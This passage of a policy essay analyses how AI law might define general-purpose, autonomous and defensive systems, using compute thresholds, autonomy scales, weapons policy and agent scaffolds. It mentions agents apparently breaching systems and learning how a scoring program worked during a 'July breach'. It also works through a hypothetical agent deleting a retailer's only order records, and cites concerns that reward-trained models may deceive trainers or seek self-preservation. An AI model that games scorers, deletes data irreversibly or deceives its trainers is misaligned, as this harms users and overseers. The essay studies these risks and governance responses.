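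Take a language model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP

That is about seven times the Commission's threshold for a general-purpose model and about a fourteenth of the threshold for systemic risk. The model also generates text, so it meets both parts of the criterion.

Now take a genome model with 40 billion parameters, trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, where each token might be one letter of DNA:

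6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The genome model used three times as much compute as the language model, though this figure is rougher if the genome model is not a dense transformer. But it outputs DNA sequences, so it probably does not meet the criterion. The Commission counts computer code as text but does not mention DNA, and its reason for singling out language hardly applies to DNA sequences, which are not used for conversation. The model could still enter the category through the exception for versatile models, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* does class Evo 2 as general-purpose. A developer who relied on the criterion alone would conclude that the model was outside the category.

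The United States briefly took a different approach. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower, because officials worried that such models might help someone design a pathogen. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

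| | Language model | Genome model |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 7.2 × 10²³ | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |
| EU general-purpose criterion | Met | Probably not met, since it generates no language |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | Below 10²⁵ | Below 10²⁵ |
| 2023 US order | Below the general threshold of 10²⁶ | Above the biological threshold of 10²³ |

The European criterion covers the language model but probably misses the genome model, because the Commission was looking for breadth. The American order would have covered the genome model and missed the language model, since the officials who wrote it were looking for danger in one field. If lawmakers chose to favour narrow AI and used the European criterion to define it, a large genome model would get the lighter treatment, and they would need a separate rule like the American one to regulate it more strictly.

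Compute also measures breadth poorly near the threshold. The Commission estimated the training compute of several existing small models. One with 3.8 billion parameters used 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which is below the threshold. Another with 600 million parameters used 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, which is above it, because its developers trained it on about eleven times as much data. These figures don't show that the smaller model can do more kinds of work. The Commission also allows developers' estimates to be off by up to 30%, which could put the smaller model on either side of the threshold.

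### The radiology model under European rules

The formula also shows how the European rules treat the company that made the radiology program. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indicator of such a change.

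Suppose the company started from the 8-billion-parameter model above, and each of its 50,000 reports contains 1,000 tokens. That makes 50 million tokens in all:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10⁷) = 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

A third of the original compute is 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, 100,000 times what the company used. To reach it with the same model, the company would have to train on 5 trillion tokens, or 5 billion radiology reports. The European Commission wants most businesses to be able to adapt models without taking on a developer's duties. Even a company that passed the one-third mark would usually have to document only its own changes. However, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that anyone who modifies a systemic-risk model on that scale takes on all the systemic-risk duties.

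If the company cannot find out how much compute the original model took, fixed figures apply, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For a model with systemic risk, the company compares its own compute with a third of 10²⁵ FLOP. For other general-purpose models, it uses a third of 10²³ FLOP, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

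The original developer therefore remains responsible for the general model, and the radiology company is responsible for its product. Nannini and colleagues describe a similar division for agents built on another company's model, where the law regulates the model and the finished system separately. If the original developer had done the radiology training itself, the Commission would treat the result as the same model, because it counts everything a developer does to a model after the main training run as part of that model's lifecycle. Under these rules, specialising a general model does not seem to make it narrow, whether the original developer or another company does it.

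This is a sensible way to handle the hard case, because the capability test applies to the model and the use test to the product, so neither has to cover both. The weak point is the one-third threshold. A company can remove a model's safeguards or give it a dangerous speciality with far less than a third of the original training compute.

### Whether generality should be the target

Wang and colleagues accept that general-purpose AI needs different policy from task-specific AI, and they give four reasons:

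- One model can serve so many uses that rules aimed at the model may miss where the risk arises.
- Evaluators cannot test it as reliably.
- It raises legal problems that task-specific systems mostly did not, including copying, libel and help with weapons, and each falls to a different group of specialists.
- Many companies have a hand in the finished product, so it is harder to establish who caused a harm.

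The radiology program illustrates the last reason. If it reported a tumour that wasn't there, the fault might lie in the original model, the extra training, the surrounding software or how the hospital used it. A court would have to separate these causes, even though the company had combined the original model and the extra training into one set of weights.

Even so, Wang and colleagues think generality makes a poor regulatory target. A rule that covers every use of a general model can rely on little besides the technical features those uses share, so it will be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". For example, a rule based on compute might cover a climate model that used a lot of it and miss a misinformation bot that used little.

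People can also work around technical definitions. Wang and colleagues give the example of the EU's rules on genetically modified crops, which applied to plants altered with recombinant DNA. Some seed producers turned instead to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may be at least as risky. The objective test for narrowness has the same weakness. If the law defined general models by self-supervision, a developer could get much of the same breadth by training on thousands of labelled tasks, or could join several narrow systems together. The capability test is harder to get around in this way because it does not depend on how the developer built the system.

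Wang and colleagues allow technical rules as a last resort, when rules about use are impractical for a given risk. The risk must also be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology itself, and the technical rule's benefits must exceed its costs. They mention nuclear safety, where governments control materials and facilities in advance because a meltdown is too serious to deal with afterwards. They also say that general-purpose AI carries a risk of catastrophe that task-specific AI does not, and that technical rules are needed in advance when the concern is about dangers people cannot anticipate.

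They are therefore closer to the supporters of separate rules than one would expect from their main argument. They object to basing AI law as a whole on generality, and would probably reject a rule that put every language model above 10²³ FLOP in a restricted class. But a restriction on a small group of highly capable general systems might meet their conditions, if its supporters could show that the danger was plausible and that no rule about uses would address it in time.

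### How other jurisdictions define it

The EU's definition is unusually detailed. Schwab and colleagues collected 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and proposals from twenty "AI middle-powers" and recorded how each document defined general-purpose AI or a related class such as generative AI. They define middle-powers as jurisdictions that host no developer of the most advanced models but still influence how people use and regulate them, which excludes the United States and China. The sample consists of the EU and nineteen others, including Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya, Korea and the United Kingdom.

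Of the 101 documents, 42 contained definitions, 52 in total. Seventeen jurisdictions had at least one definition, and Peru, South Africa and Switzerland had none. Only the EU's definitions, taken together, covered all six features used in the comparison: large scale, ability to perform a variety of tasks, training on vast unlabelled data, use as a foundation for other systems, advanced capability, and potential for high impact.

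Just over two thirds of the definitions did not mention the ability to perform a variety of tasks, which is what generality means. The most common feature was training on unlabelled data, which appeared in 22 definitions. So lawmakers in these jurisdictions have used something like the objective test more often than the capability test. Another 18 definitions contained none of the six features because they defined generative AI by the kind of content it produces. Such a definition could put a model that only generates music in the same class as a general chatbot.

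Definitions based on generality are scarce in the study partly because the researchers chose to include 18 definitions of generative AI. About half of the other 34 definitions mention a variety of tasks. The study's method also partly explains the EU's perfect score, because the researchers drew their six features partly from the EU's own Act. They also say that their sample does not represent middle powers as a whole.

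Another finding depends less on those choices. Only five of the twenty binding laws in the collection define general-purpose AI. The others impose duties that apply to it without saying what it is. Definitions are more common in guidance and strategy papers, where a vague phrase has few legal consequences. Of the seventeen jurisdictions with definitions, only the EU and Korea add a numerical threshold or let an authority designate a model. In the other fifteen, a developer has only a written description to compare with its model. A country that wanted to regulate narrow systems more lightly would find few legal definitions to borrow.

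### The seven systems

The table applies the three tests to the seven systems introduced earlier. The capability column describes the model itself, without any restrictions the seller has placed around it.

| System | Objective test | Use test | Capability test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow, unless adaptation counts |
| Genome language model | General | Narrow | Disputed |
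| Malware filter | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow |
| Ship's gun | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow |
| Chatbot without tools | General | General | General |
| Coding agent | General | Narrow, if programming is one job | General |
| Hacking model for vetted defenders | General | Narrow | General |

Only the malware filter and the gun are clearly narrow on every test. The objective test may not apply to the gun, since engineers can program it to track missiles without training a model, but nobody would call the gun general.

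AlphaFold 3 is narrow if testers evaluate it as released, but it looks less narrow if they may adapt it to design new proteins. The genome model is harder to classify. Its developers trained it to predict DNA, not to perform a particular biological task, so it counts as general under the test based on training objective. It seems narrow in that it handles only biological sequences, but it can score mutations and propose new stretches of DNA for almost any organism. Different people could count that as one task or hundreds.

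The use test would give six of the seven systems the lighter treatment. It would include the hacking model, whose seller offers it for finding and repairing software flaws, even though the same weights could be used to converse about almost anything. It might also include the coding agent, since a company can truthfully say it sells a tool for programmers. But an agent that can write and run programs can do most of what programs can do, such as send messages, move money or search a network for weaknesses. If all of that counted as one job, the word "narrow" would lose most of its usefulness to a regulator.

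## Autonomy: when a tool becomes an agent

The danger of a coding agent's breadth depends partly on how much the agent does without anyone's involvement. People use the word "autonomy" for at least four things:

- acting without approval, so that an action takes effect before a person has agreed to it
- working for a long time without help
- choosing sub-goals, meaning intermediate aims on the way to the user's goal
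- reaching into the outside world, for example by sending messages, spending money or moving machinery

A system can have some of these without the others. The ship's gun fires without approval but does not choose sub-goals. A model without tools may work on a proof for hours but cannot change anything outside the conversation. A coding agent may choose its own sub-goals and have access to all of a company's servers, yet need its user's approval for every command. A law that restricted "autonomous" systems without defining the term could cover all three or none.

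### Measuring approval, sub-goals and reach

Approval is the easiest to record because an auditor can read an agent's logs and work out what share of its important actions a person approved in advance. That figure could be misleading because disengaged users may approve requests without care, as *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* warns (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). To check for this, the auditor could add a few harmful requests to the real ones and count how many the user refuses.

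Sub-goals are harder to measure. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) distinguish goal autonomy, which they think only the human user has, from solution autonomy, the agent's freedom to choose how to reach the goal. The distinction blurs in long tasks, because reaching one goal involves pursuing others. In the July breach, for example, learning how the scoring program worked became a sub-goal. Testers could give a system a loosely worded goal and count the steps it takes that nobody specified and that fall outside the task.

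Testers can assess a system's reach before it runs by listing its tools, accounts and permissions. Nannini and colleagues think companies that provide agents should start legal compliance by listing each agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. Such a list will understate the reach of an agent that can find and exploit a security flaw.

### METR's time horizon

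The best-known measure of length is METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks (2025)* introduced it as the time people typically take to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR first times skilled people on a set of tasks. It then runs each model about eight times on every task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is:

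P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% horizon, and b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. To find the 80% horizon, set P to 0.8 and solve for t:

t = h × 2^(−1.39/b)

If h is 60 minutes and b is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 12 minutes. A model that "can do one-hour tasks" in METR's sense may therefore be dependable only on much shorter ones, and the lower figure matters more to someone deciding whether to leave an agent alone overnight.

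The 2025 paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and a horizon of 214 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI had released the previous August. A correction in March lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it cannot reliably measure how far newer models have gone beyond that.

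The horizon also has limits that longer tasks would not fix. It refers to the time a person would need, not to how long the agent runs. The tasks come from software, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) warns that AI ability varies greatly between kinds of task. The result also depends on the scaffold. METR runs most models in its own scaffold, and it left some older models out of its January update partly because they would have needed major changes to how the scaffold lets them use tools. Most importantly, the horizon measures how much a system could do unaided, but its owner may still require it to ask permission often.

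### Five roles for the user

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea machines from a distance. Car makers use a similar scale for self-driving. For AI agents, *Defining AI Agents* (2026) finds scales based on how well the agent performs, on the agent's role, and on the user's role. Feng, McDonald and Zhang use the user's role:

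| Level | User's role | Who plans and acts | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans, and the agent helps when asked | Direct everything |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, often in parallel | Edit the plan or take over the agent's work |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice and preferences | Comment, pause the agent or request changes |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone unless it is blocked or needs a signature | Approve, refuse or supply a password |
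| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything | Read the logs or use an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with one agent that is asked for a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy. The model, tools and computer are the same at every level. At level 1 the user looks for sources and data, while the agent suggests searches and summarises what the user finds. At level 3 the agent drafts a plan, and the user might tell it to leave out the statistics for now. At level 4 the agent chooses the data itself and asks the user only for things like a login or approval of the report's format. At level 5 it delivers the finished report.

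They conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. This is right when a developer wants to reduce autonomy, since a very capable model can be made to wait for permission. It is less true when a developer wants to increase autonomy, because no design decision will enable a weak model to finish a month-long project. Developers can also easily reverse the decision, which matters if a rule is more lenient toward capable systems that ask for permission first.

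Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates to make the decision checkable. A third party would test an agent and certify the highest level at which it may operate, and the developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the agent's tools or environment. The proposed "assisted evaluation" starts with no user involvement and adds more in each round until the agent passes. An agent that passes without any involvement counts as level 5. But the procedure partly measures ability, so an incompetent agent that never consults anyone would fail the early rounds and could be assigned a low level, even though its developer had given it complete freedom. A certifier would also need to check what the agent does when nobody stops it, including when it is failing.

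### Autonomy in a wider profile

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes AI agents on four dimensions, each running from 0 to 5: autonomy, generality, efficacy (the power to affect an environment) and goal complexity (how many sub-goals a system can plan and balance).

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
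| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The car is the most autonomous of the four but less general than the chatbot. AlphaGo is as autonomous as the tool-using Claude, but it can affect only a game of Go. A rule based on autonomy alone would therefore put the car in the strictest class and treat AlphaGo like a general agent with access to a computer.

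The efficacy scores depend on how much influence an agent has and where it acts. An agent with slight influence scores 1 in a simulation, 2 if it acts only through people and 3 in the physical world, and each increase in influence adds a point. An agent that deletes a hospital's records from a command line fits none of these three environments well, because it doesn't act through people or touch any physical object, yet the damage could be permanent.

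Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest reassessing agents for each deployment because new tools or memory can change a model's profile. They also ask at what point a modified agent becomes a different agent. They think full autonomy is undesirable unless people have contained the system's effects, aligned it robustly and limited its capabilities.

### The case against full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) takes a firmer position. The paper came from researchers at Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents broke into the following year. Its scale ranks systems by how much the model controls the flow of the program. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on which code runs next. At successively higher levels, the output determines which of two paths the program takes, then which function it calls, then whether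 it continues with another step. At the highest level, the model writes new code and the system runs it.

Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Each level takes some control away from the developer or user.
2. The underlying models make mistakes, and in a multi-step agent one mistake can cause others.
3. Developers can limit an agent that uses only functions they wrote, but an agent that writes its own code may create processes those limits do not cover. Steps that seem safe separately may also be dangerous in combination.
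4. Greater autonomy brings some benefits, such as saving users time, but semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance of benefit and risk.
5. Full autonomy has no clear benefit of its own to set against its foreseeable harms, so nobody should develop it.

One example used to support this argument is from 1980, when American computers wrongly reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared the warning with other systems and found the error. The incident is a good argument for independent checks, particularly before an irreversible action. It is weaker evidence about AI agents, because the fault was a false reading and no machine was pursuing a goal.

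The definition of full autonomy matters more. Mitchell and colleagues define fully autonomous agents as able to write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints", but their table describes the same level simply as a model that creates and executes new code. That description includes ordinary coding agents, which programmers use every day, often inside a restricted folder and with approval required for risky commands. The objection to such agents is much more persuasive if it applies only to those whose limits people cannot enforce. Feng and colleagues would allow their level 5 agents in closed environments, but OpenAI also thought it had isolated its agents before the July breach.

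### A gun that fires by itself

A ship's missile-defence gun is a difficult case for anyone who objects to autonomy in itself. It can kill without anyone approving each shot, because an incoming missile leaves no time for approval. But the crew knows what the gun will do, and the gun cannot make plans of its own, such as attacking a port to make the ship safer.

The United States sets its policy on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It requires realistic testing and designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon should also stay within the time and area its commander intended,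 and stop or request instructions if it cannot. The directive does not ban these weapons or require a person to approve every shot.

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use in the field. The directive exempts several classes from this review, including operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships or bases against sudden or overwhelming attacks, provided that they target objects and not people. The gun gets lighter treatment because its targets, place and purpose are limited and somebody can switch it off.

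These limits do not prevent every accident. In 1991 the automatic gun on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship USS Missouri had released to confuse missiles, and some of the rounds hit the Missouri. But the gun did not then look for other ways to destroy the strips, as a general agent might have. The gun's exemption is therefore a poor precedent for letting general agents act without approval, even in defence.

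### The same weights in two arrangements

Suppose a small retailer's website has slowed down. The owner describes the problem to a chatbot, which replies that the server's disk may be full and suggests deleting old files. The owner checks which files are safe to delete and deletes them.

A few months later the site slows down again. This time a contractor puts the same model into a scaffold with a terminal and an administrator's password, and gives it the goal of making the site fast.

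1. The model outputs a command that lists the largest folders. The scaffold runs it and adds the result to the record.
2. The record now shows that a folder called "old" fills most of the disk. The model outputs a command to delete it.
3. The scaffold runs the command and reports that the disk has space again.
4. The model outputs a command to test the site. The site is fast, and the model signals that it has finished.

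The folder contained the only copies of the customers' past orders.

The model's weights are the same in both cases, so given identical text, it would compute the same probabilities for its next word. If it suggests deleting the folder, the chatbot shows the owner a sentence to check, while the scaffold carries out the deletion. The scaffold also gave the model feedback, which let it work through several steps, and the password expanded what it could access.

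Osmond and Jego (2026) conclude from cases like this in *Mind the Gap* that agency lies in the loop, the tools and the permissions. On their view, an advanced model that only generates text has no agency, while a smaller, older model running in a loop with permission to change a database is highly agentic. They criticise the EU AI Act for describing autonomy as a matter of degree, because they think moving from a single answer to a continuous loop is a structural change.

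Adding the loop changes the system's structure, but once a loop exists, most of the important differences are matters of degree. The contractor could have let the model read files but not delete them, or required approval only for deletions. The model's capability also matters. A weak model might repeat the same failed command all night, while a stronger one could get around a restriction.

The best answer is probably to divide the duties according to what each party controls. The contractor who deployed the agent chose the password and knew, or could have found out, what was on the server. Duties covering permissions, backups and approval should fall on whoever makes those choices. A company that sells scaffolds controls the default settings, so it could be required to make the agent get approval before deleting anything, unless the customer turns that setting off. But a rule that applied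 only to scaffolds would fail, because a competent programmer can write a simple scaffold in an afternoon.

The model's developer cannot know about the retailer's folder, but it can find out whether the model tends to delete things without checking and whether it could break into other companies if given a terminal. A rule about dangerous abilities should therefore apply to the developer and require tests with a good scaffold, since somebody will eventually build one. Such a rule matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer has little control after release. When a laboratory runs its own model on its own machines, as in the July breach, one company has all of these duties.

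### How current law answers

European law already divides duties in roughly this way, though not according to autonomy. The AI Act does not define "agent", but most agents count as AI systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the Act gives duties to the providers of models and systems and to the deployers who use the systems. The heaviest duties for systems apply only to "high-risk" ones, such as those intended for certain uses in education or the administration of justice. Those duties will not take effect until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

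Whether a system counts as high-risk therefore depends more on its intended use than on its freedom to act. Nannini and colleagues class an agent that screens and ranks job applicants as high-risk, even though it may only produce a list for a manager to read. The retailer's agent would probably fall outside this category, although it could destroy the business's records in seconds. The category exists to protect people in sensitive situations, not to measure how hard a system is to control.

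Gardhouse and colleagues describe draft guidelines from May 2026 that treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms. Merely stating that such uses are forbidden is not enough if the materials show that they are feasible and foreseeable. A company that later changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must then help with documents and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system that way.

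Osmond and Jego think these roles break down when a deployer puts an openly available model in a loop and connects it to a live database. The Act may be clearer than they suggest, since someone who builds a system and puts it into service under their own name is ordinarily its provider. But if the system is not high-risk, its provider has few duties, and the retailer's contractor is largely unregulated by the Act.

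The most advanced models get closer attention. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that, under the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers of systemic-risk models must test them in ways that bring out their abilities, including with tools and scaffolds. They must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. These duties come close to the developer's duty in the retailer example. The Code is voluntary, but developers who follow it are presumed to comply with the Act.

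Tests cannot anticipate everything that happens after deployment. In an experiment by Anthropic, its model Claude ran a small office shop, where it sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to employees who asked. A later version performed much better in Anthropic's own offices, but at the Wall Street Journal the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Gardhouse and colleagues use the case to show that agents may be competent at some tasks and fail unpredictably at others. Much of the difference between the two offices came from the people dealing with the agent, whom a developer cannot test in advance.

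Reed and colleagues find the same difficulty in British regulation of finance, data protection and online platforms. Regulators hold the firm that uses a system responsible because they assume the firm understands and controls what happens. With agents, the developer may know how the model tends to fail, another company may have chosen the tools, and only the user knows the setting. Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated firm primarily responsible but give the others duties that reflect what they know and control. Nannini and colleagues are stricter about high-risk agents whose behaviour changes during use in ways the provider cannot trace. They think such agents cannot currently meet the AI Act's requirements.

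### A capable AI that does not act

A different approach is to build a highly capable model that has no goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose such a design, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They worry about both of the usual ways of training models, because a model trained to imitate people may pick up human aims such as self-preservation, and a model trained to maximise reward may learn that deceiving its trainers increases its reward.

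The proposed Scientist AI would learn to explain observations. A world model would generate theories that could account for the data, and a second part would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Training would not reward the system for pleasing the user or bringing about any outcome. The system would treat what people write as evidence to explain. If someone writes on a web page that a drug is safe, the system should learn that somebody made the claim, perhaps because the drug is safe or because the writer sells it.

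The designers suggest using Scientist AI for research, and also as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent acted, the guardrail would estimate the probability of harm across all the theories it considered plausible, and would block the action if the total exceeded a limit:

P(harm | action) = Σ P(theory) × P(harm | action, theory)

Take the command to delete the retailer's "old" folder, with three theories about its contents. The numbers are only illustrative.

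| Theory about the folder | Probability | Chance of serious harm if deleted | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates of other files | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Files that somebody still uses | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.016 |
| The only copies of past orders | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.019 |

The total risk is about 3.6%, so a guardrail with a 1% limit would block the command. A system that used only the most likely theory would estimate the risk at 0.1% and let the command run. This is why Bengio's team wants the model to consider several theories and report its uncertainty accurately.

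The system cannot calculate exactly over all plausible theories of anything as complicated as the real world, so it must approximate, and the approximation might leave out the one unusual theory that matters. Somebody also has to define harm and set the limit. Bengio has said that the guardrail must be at least as intelligent as the agent it watches, which means building one very capable system to contain another. The guardrail and agent together are still an agent, though a more cautious one.

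A person could also misuse Scientist AI as the core of an agent by writing a loop that queries it for the command most likely to achieve a goal, runs that command and repeats. Training a model without goals would not prevent this, so developers would still need to control access to the weights. The design might help more with the danger that a model pursues aims nobody gave it, because any aim would have to come from the person who built the loop.

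Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to develop the design, with about $30 million from donors. It planned to show that the method works on openly available models, then seek support for larger versions. LawZero does not appear to have released a complete Scientist AI or shown one supervising a leading agent. The design is still mainly a research proposal, so a rule that relied on it would be premature.

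### Why tools tend to become agents

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that restrictions of this kind would be hard to sustain. His essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* was partly a reply to proposals like Karnofsky's. The title is not about desires. Gwern's claim is that people will turn tools into agents because agents are more useful and learn better. He argues in four steps:

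1. A tool's advice is worth nothing until somebody acts on it. People are slow and expensive, so a company that lets its system act directly can beat one that waits for approval, most obviously in fields such as share trading.
2. An agent can learn more from less data. A passive system learns from whatever its developers supply, while an agent can choose the example or experiment that would teach it most.
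3. Even answering a question involves choices, such as which part of an image to examine, what to look up and how long to keep computing. A system trained by reinforcement learning, in which actions that lead to better results become more likely, can learn to make these choices well.
4. Agents will therefore earn more and also become better at the tools' own work, so developers who build only tools will fall behind.

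Much of what has happened since supports him. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models to reason at length before answering, and they sell the same models as coding agents that run programs and learn from the errors. The second and third steps look particularly strong.

But those steps mostly concern choices inside the computation or in a training environment. AlphaGo learned by playing against itself and chose which moves to examine, but its reach was limited to a Go board. Gwern's argument about learning is a good reason to expect systems that work for a long time and choose their own sub-goals, but a weaker reason to expect that they must have unrestricted reach or act without approval.

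Bengio's team answers the point about experiments more directly. Their system could calculate which experiment would best distinguish between its theories, and scientists could decide whether to run it. This would keep much of the advantage of choosing data well, but the work would move only as fast as the scientists. That delay might not matter in a trial that takes months, but it might be serious in software, where an agent can test hundreds of changes in the time a person takes to read one. Developers could let the agent test freely on an isolated copy of the software and require approval before the result goes live.

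The economic step is harder to answer. Approval costs more as the number of decisions rises, and a company under pressure may drop it even if the agent learns nothing from the extra freedom. Full autonomy can also lose money, as it did in the office shop, but better models would remove that deterrent. A rule could require approval only for actions that are hard or impossible to undo, such as deleting the retailer's orders, and leave the agent free to list folders and test the site. Companies would have much less to gain by evading this rule than one that required approval for every command.

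## Defence: purpose, design, effect and user

Limits on autonomy determine how much a system may do by itself. They do not help a government decide which systems deserve lighter rules, or public money, because they protect people. For that it needs a test of whether a system is defensive, and there are four candidates:

- purpose: the maker built the system to protect people or property
- design: the system can protect and can do little else
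- effect: when both sides have the system, defenders gain more from it than attackers
- user: only defenders can obtain the system

### Three systems under the four tests

The malware filter comes closest to passing. Its maker sells it for protection, and its only output is a decision to deliver or block an attachment. Even this design is not purely protective, because a criminal can buy a copy and keep rewriting new malware until the filter lets it through. But the criminal has to repeat that work whenever the maker updates the filter, and the filter still stops older malware for every customer, so the net effect probably favours defenders. The filter fails the user test because anyone can buy it, but that failure matters little if the net effect is defensive.

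A vaccine-design model is harder to classify. Suppose it proposes versions of a virus's outer protein that should provoke a strong immune response. To do this, it must predict how changes in the protein affect the immune system's ability to recognise it. Someone with harmful aims could use the same predictions to look for a virus that existing vaccines would not stop. The model therefore passes the purpose test but fails the design test. Its net effect depends on things outside the model, such as how fast factories can produce a new vaccine.

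Before AI, data used to design vaccines could also be used to make viruses. When scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19, drug companies soon began designing vaccines from it. A Swiss laboratory used the same data to rebuild the virus within 33 days, as Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022) describe in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*.

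A tool that finds software flaws might pass or fail the purpose test depending on who built it, even if the code were the same in both cases. It fails the design test because its output, such as a report that a program mishandles long file names, can help an attacker as well as a defender. If a developer made the tool output only repaired code, an attacker could still compare the old and new versions to find the flaw.

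| System | Purpose | Design | Effect | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware filter | Defensive | Nearly defensive | Probably defensive | Not restricted |
| Vaccine-design model | Defensive | Dual use | Uncertain | Depends on whether the maker publishes the weights |
| Finder of software flaws | Depends on the maker | Dual use | Depends on investment and patching | Defensive if the maker restricts access |

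International law already has a purpose test. The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention lets a state keep germs and toxins only if peaceful work, such as protecting people against disease, justifies both the kind and the amount. A laboratory may keep a little of a pathogen to test a vaccine, but it would have to justify keeping a tank of it. An inspector could in principle check the type and quantity as evidence of purpose, although Brackmann and colleagues note that this treaty, unlike the one on chemical weapons, has no verification system. An AI model would give an inspector much less evidence, because one copy of a vaccine-design model is enough for either defence or weapons work, and the copy looks the same in both cases.

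### Differential development and d/acc

The idea of favouring protective technology comes from outside law. Bostrom's 2002 principle of differential technological development is advice about timing. He thought people would probably develop any feasible and profitable technology sooner or later, but could influence the order. He therefore recommended slowing down dangerous technologies, particularly those that threaten humanity's survival, and speeding up those that reduce such threats. For example, he wanted defences against nanotechnology weapons to be in place before many independent powers could build such weapons.

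Buterin developed a similar idea in *My techno-optimism* (2023) under the name d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential, and "acc" is short for acceleration. He sorts protective technology into four kinds:

- large-scale physical defence, such as resilient infrastructure
- biological defence, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and early detection of outbreaks
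- cyber-defence, such as encryption and secure hardware
- information defence, such as tools that help people judge whether a claim is true

Buterin distinguishes cyber-defence from information defence by whether reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. Nearly everyone agrees that a person emptying someone else's account is attacking. But people who disagree about politics may each regard the other side's posts as the attack, so a "defensive" misinformation filter could easily become a tool for censorship. This is a particular problem for the purpose test, because the people running the filter may sincerely believe that it protects the public.

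Decentralisation matters to Buterin because he fears concentrated power as well as runaway AI. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he warned that giving all the power to one strong organisation would create a Big Brother nobody could escape. He put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction, at about 8 or 9%, down from 10% a year earlier.

Buterin does not claim that protective technology is enough to deal with superintelligence. In *My techno-optimism*, he doubts that people using AI as a hand-held tool could keep up with a superintelligence that thinks a thousand times faster, and he suggests connecting people and computers much more closely, beginning with brain-computer interfaces. According to Bitcoinist, by January 2025 he thought superintelligence might be as little as five years away, and that in this case accelerating good technology would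 not be enough. *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (Buterin, 2025) therefore added proposals for legal liability and for a temporary global pause imposed through hardware.

Differential development is a better guide to spending than to drafting exemptions. Neither Bostrom nor Buterin makes "defensive" a legal category, and their principles do not need one. A foundation choosing between two grants only has to judge which project is more protective, and a wrong choice wastes some money. A law that exempts defensive systems must classify every system as exempt or not, and developers will present their products as favourably as they can.

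### A drug-discovery model with its scoring reversed

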